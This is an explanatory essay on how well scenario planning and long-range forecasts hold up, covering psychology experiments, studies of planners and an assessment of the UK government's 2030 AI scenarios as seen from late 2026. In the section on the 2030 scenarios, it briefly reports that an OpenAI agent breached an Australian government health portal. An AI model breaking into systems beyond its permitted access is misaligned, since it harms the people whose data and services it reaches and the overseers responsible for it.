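In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. But the average estimate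 (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second.

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. It is a problem for scenario planners because the invasion made the suspension more believable by giving it a cause, and good scenarios are supposed to explain causes.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when experts worked through scenarios about the future of Canada, including some in which Quebec seceded. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Specialists whom Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, were the most affected. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities. Foxes who know a subject well can probably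 fill in a story's details most easily, and planners like to invite them.

Canada's staying together is weak evidence of a mistake, since Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. The totals above 100% are better evidence, because they are wrong whatever the outcome.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70% chance that today's arrangements for governing AI will continue and a 30% chance of something else. She then writes three stories, about a treaty, a government takeover of the AI companies, and a complete breakdown of regulation. Each now seems to deserve 20%, and she leaves the original 70% alone, so the total is 130%. If she scales everything down to add up to 100%, the chance of change is

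60 / 130 ≈ 46%

Her estimate has risen from 30% to 46%, although she has learned nothing new. Organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught people to imagine more futures and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Checking the total is useful, but in her case it removes only part of the error.

### Confidence and framing

For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement and found only three, all on students.

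Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they became less overconfident. However, the study had no control group, so thinking about the question for longer might have had the same effect.

*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) had 186 participants make forecasts for the next 50 years after reading one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The two experiments may not contradict each other, because they measured different things. Someone can give a wider range and also feel surer of the forecast in the middle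 of it.

Contrasting scenarios can push people further towards one extreme. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts based on a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. In another experiment, people setting production levels made worse choices when they received best-case and worst-case scenarios in addition to past data. They seemed to rely on whichever scenario matched the latest figure. AI planners could easily do the same by taking a scenario of fast progress more seriously after an impressive new model comes out.

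A concrete story makes an unusual outcome easier to take seriously. Scenarios can therefore reduce overconfidence, but they can also inflate the probability people assign to vivid outcomes. Schoemaker sees this as using one bias to counter another. It helps people whose ranges are too narrow, such as those whose 90% ranges for the growth of computing power contain the right answer only half the time. But someone who correctly thinks an event has a 5% chance becomes less accurate if a good story raises the estimate to 15%.

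The third experiment is the most favourable to scenario planning. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs may sound better than one that loses 400. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have spent time on a careful process may feel they have decided well even if they haven't.

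### A test on transport planners

Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments with people who plan or use transport for a living, including company executives and government officials. The experts judged whether American transport agencies should invest in projects such as highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They filled in a questionnaire before and after a morning spent discussing one scenario. In the afternoon they heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios, then filled in the questionnaire a third time.

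In one of the experiments, the scenarios led the experts to change 70% of their judgements, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% at the start to 81.4% at the end.

More worryingly, experts in the morning session tended to favour investments that did well in the scenario they happened to get. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, and the questionnaire asked about the next 30 years in general, not about the scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% of all changes. This comparison is slightly circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. It still suggests that a planner who reads only one detailed scenario, such as AI 2027, may come to prefer policies that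 suit that future.

Experts who were certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements after the morning session, compared with 71% for the whole group. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people most likely to be overconfident.

In the last experiment, 27 experts chose between four investment strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to only setting money aside, the most flexible.

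| Strategy | Before scenarios | After scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

This is the best evidence that scenarios affect the choices of professional planners. But the statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears. The study also had no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have produced the same shift. And a flexible plan is not always better. If a bridge is about to fail, repairing it is probably better than keeping the money available for other futures.

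### Companies that use scenarios

A 2001 study, summarised by Phadnis and colleagues, found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful companies can more easily afford planning departments, so the profits may have come before the planning. A better study would follow companies from before they adopted scenario planning and compare them with similar companies that adopted it later.

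Even a useful effect of scenario planning would be hard to detect. Suppose scenarios raise the share of major decisions that turn out well from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need about 385 decisions made with scenarios and 385 made without them to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A single company makes very few major decisions, and many firms keep their planning methods private.

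Shell's experience with the 1973 oil embargo did much to popularize scenario planning, but it is weak evidence that the method works. It is a single case, and people picked it because it went well. It offers no comparison with a similar oil company that had no scenarios, and Shell might have responded well without them. By Wack's own account, little of Shell was acting on the scenarios, which further weakens the link between them and the company's response.

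By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. Suppose the method were useless, and each of those 380 companies had an independent 1% chance of looking brilliantly prepared for some later crisis. The chance of at least one success story would still be

1 − 0.99^380 ≈ 98%

Other famous successes would therefore add little unless researchers also counted the failures.

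There is even less evidence about governments. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenario planning in the public and private sectors. It drew some lessons about how organisations use scenarios, but concluded that more research was needed, with a broader base of evidence.

### Scoring predictions decades later

Old predictions whose dates have passed provide another kind of evidence. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to judge the list. They considered fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. The best included satellite broadcasts to people's homes and widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation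 and mining with nuclear explosives.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions were accurate. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, 5 to 1 in favour, is a probability of 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a higher probability than that. If this reading is right, they were hugely overconfident.

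It is still hard to say how good they were at forecasting, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. Some of the predictions were also too vague for the judges to agree on.

About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. This may encourage AI planners, although part of the difference could be luck. If the 100 predictions were spread evenly over Albright's nine fields, each would have about 11. With a 45% success rate in every field, the chance that at least one field would have nine or more correct predictions is about 13%.

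*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did little or no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Similarly, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was more accurate about AI systems than about politics. Planners should therefore probably allow for a wider range of social outcomes than technical ones, even when they feel equally sure about both.

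### From 25 years to several centuries

Predictions of slow changes in world politics have a somewhat better record. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 people did so in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The table gives their average squared error. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25.

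| Topic | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons clearly did better than other forecasters. They also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though that rate was calculated from the actual outcomes. Specialists on borders had no such advantage.

This is evidence that some forecasts 25 years ahead are better than guesses. But the nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and it isn't clear that AI is one.

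Forecasts also became less accurate the further ahead the events were, and the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. If the error kept growing at a constant rate, forecasts about borders would become no better than always answering 50% after about 44 years, and non-specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons after about 110 years. Both figures are far below 10,000 years, but they are rough because nobody knows whether the error would keep growing at the same rate.

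In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked about the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers with what each group's ten-year answer would imply if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| Years ahead | Specialists | Constant hazard | Others | Constant hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
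| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' answers fit a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year quite well. The others' answers rise too slowly to fit one, though averaging people who disagree would explain some of this. The specialists' consistency doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate. Nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022, an outcome with a probability of 89% under the specialists' forecast and 82% under the other one. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.09, so those 25 years provide very little evidence about which group was right. The 100-year forecasts cannot be fully scored until 2097.

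There is no record of probability forecasts to examine for horizons of several centuries. Testing 200-year forecasts today would require precise forecasts made in 1826. Tegmark's twelve scenarios, and any estimate of how long a locked-in government would last, therefore have to rest on arguments about physics and hazard rates. Some of those arguments are good, but no forecaster has shown skill at applying them over such periods.

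Rare disasters are difficult to learn from even over short periods. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had begun within the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else, because they had given it a lower probability. In the same way, a forecaster who says there is almost no risk of an AI catastrophe will score very well until one happens.

### The 2030 scenarios, seen from late 2026

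In January 2024, the UK Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for 2030 and warned that parts of them might soon become dated. In late 2026 it is too early to judge them fully, but it is possible to check which of the five uncertainties behind them have narrowed.

The range of plausible futures has narrowed most on AI capability. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This effectively rules out the AI Disappoints scenario, in which AI improves only somewhat from the early 2020s. The investor disappointment in that scenario has still partly occurred. Reuters reported in November 2026 that technology shares had fallen sharply, partly because of doubts about returns on AI spending. The scenario linked investor disappointment to weak AI, but investors can also lose confidence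 while AI is improving quickly.

Every scenario scores either 1 or 5 for access. In reality, a few companies have the strongest systems, but others follow closely behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. None of the five scenarios describes this middle position, even though it affects policy. A government might have a few months to prepare for the free release of a dangerous ability, rather than having no time or never needing to prepare.

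Safety remains uncertain, and two reports make the highest safety scores look doubtful. In its October 2026 review, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not their safeguards. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to oversee.

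More than a billion people use AI, so low use is no longer plausible. The economic effects are less clear, and the economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that the signs of higher productivity were "debatable and not large". Global cooperation is still limited and far from a treaty, though Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

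GO-Science did not define its scores by measurable tests, so scoring the present is a matter of judgement. A reasonable attempt for late 2026 is 5 for capability, 2 for safety, 4 for use and 2 for cooperation, with access anywhere from 2 to 4. Adding up the differences from each scenario's scores gives these distances, where a lower number is a closer match:

| Scenario | Access = 2 | Access = 3 | Access = 4 |
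| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| AI "Wild West" | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| AI Disappoints | 10 | 11 | 12 |

AI Disappoints is the furthest from reality in every column, but a one-point difference in access is enough to change which scenario is closest. Planners should therefore not conclude that the world is "in" one of the other four.

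Each of those four scenarios has come partly true. As in Knife's Edge, very capable general systems are spreading quickly and are hard to evaluate. Wild West has many developers, including some in authoritarian states, but its AI is only moderately capable, which is out of date. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, misuse and accidents involving open models cause serious harm. Accidents have happened, but one of the best known involved a closed system. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, though the prime minister described the direct effects as minor. The workforce scenario includes a strong public backlash, and an AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But the AI systems in that scenario are narrow, while today's leading systems are general.

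Some of this could reverse by 2030 if, for example, governments restricted downloadable models or signed a serious agreement. A return to the AI of the early 2020s is much less likely, so AI Disappoints is the only scenario planners can confidently drop. They should also add a scenario in which progress stalls at today's level, because the set was published too early to include one.

### Judging a set of scenarios

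Planners can check whether a set contained what happened, but this is a weak test because a large enough set contains every outcome. The test should be harder to pass when the set keeps fewer futures. If all 32 of GO-Science's original combinations had been equally likely, a random choice of five would have included the right one 16% of the time, and a random choice of 13 would have included it 41% of the time. Real futures aren't equally likely, so a fair test should also compare the set with a simple rule, such as assuming that current trends continue.

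The distance between the most extreme scenarios in a set is a poor measure of coverage. GO-Science's set, for example, includes both ends of the scale for access but nothing in the middle. A better measure would be how far a plausible future can be from the nearest scenario. A set can also be too wide to use, as Wack found when he presented six scenarios to Shell's managers.

Both tests are easier if planners say in advance what would count as a match. GO-Science could have defined a capability score of 5 by listing tasks that AI would be able to do. Benchmarks are less suitable because AI systems often reach top scores on the leading ones within two years of the benchmarks' release, as Sarma and colleagues note.

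The most important test is whether the scenarios changed a decision for the better. GO-Science recommends measures against bias, training in AI skills and stronger international cooperation because they would help in all its scenarios. This advice still looks sensible in late 2026, but many officials would probably have supported it without the scenarios. To show that scenarios changed a decision, planners need to record their plans before the exercise begins.

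Researchers have mostly tested AI scenarios against only the first of these standards, and only in part. The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027, but that is one detailed story with two endings, and its authors did most of the grading. Polyscene's designers checked a whole set of scenarios against later events, but those events were wars and shipping disruptions rather than developments in AI. No one seems to have systematically tested whether any set of AI scenarios is wide enough or has improved a policy.

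A controlled test of the last question would be fairly cheap. Mayer, Fischbach and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool based on either scenarios or forecasts. An AI version could ask officials to write a plan for inspecting large training runs. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive a set of scenarios, and the others a briefing of the same length based on forecasts. Judges who did not know which material each official had received could then test the plans against futures that neither group had seen. This would show whether the scenarios had helped officials write a plan that works when the future is unfamiliar, though not whether the scenarios had predicted anything.
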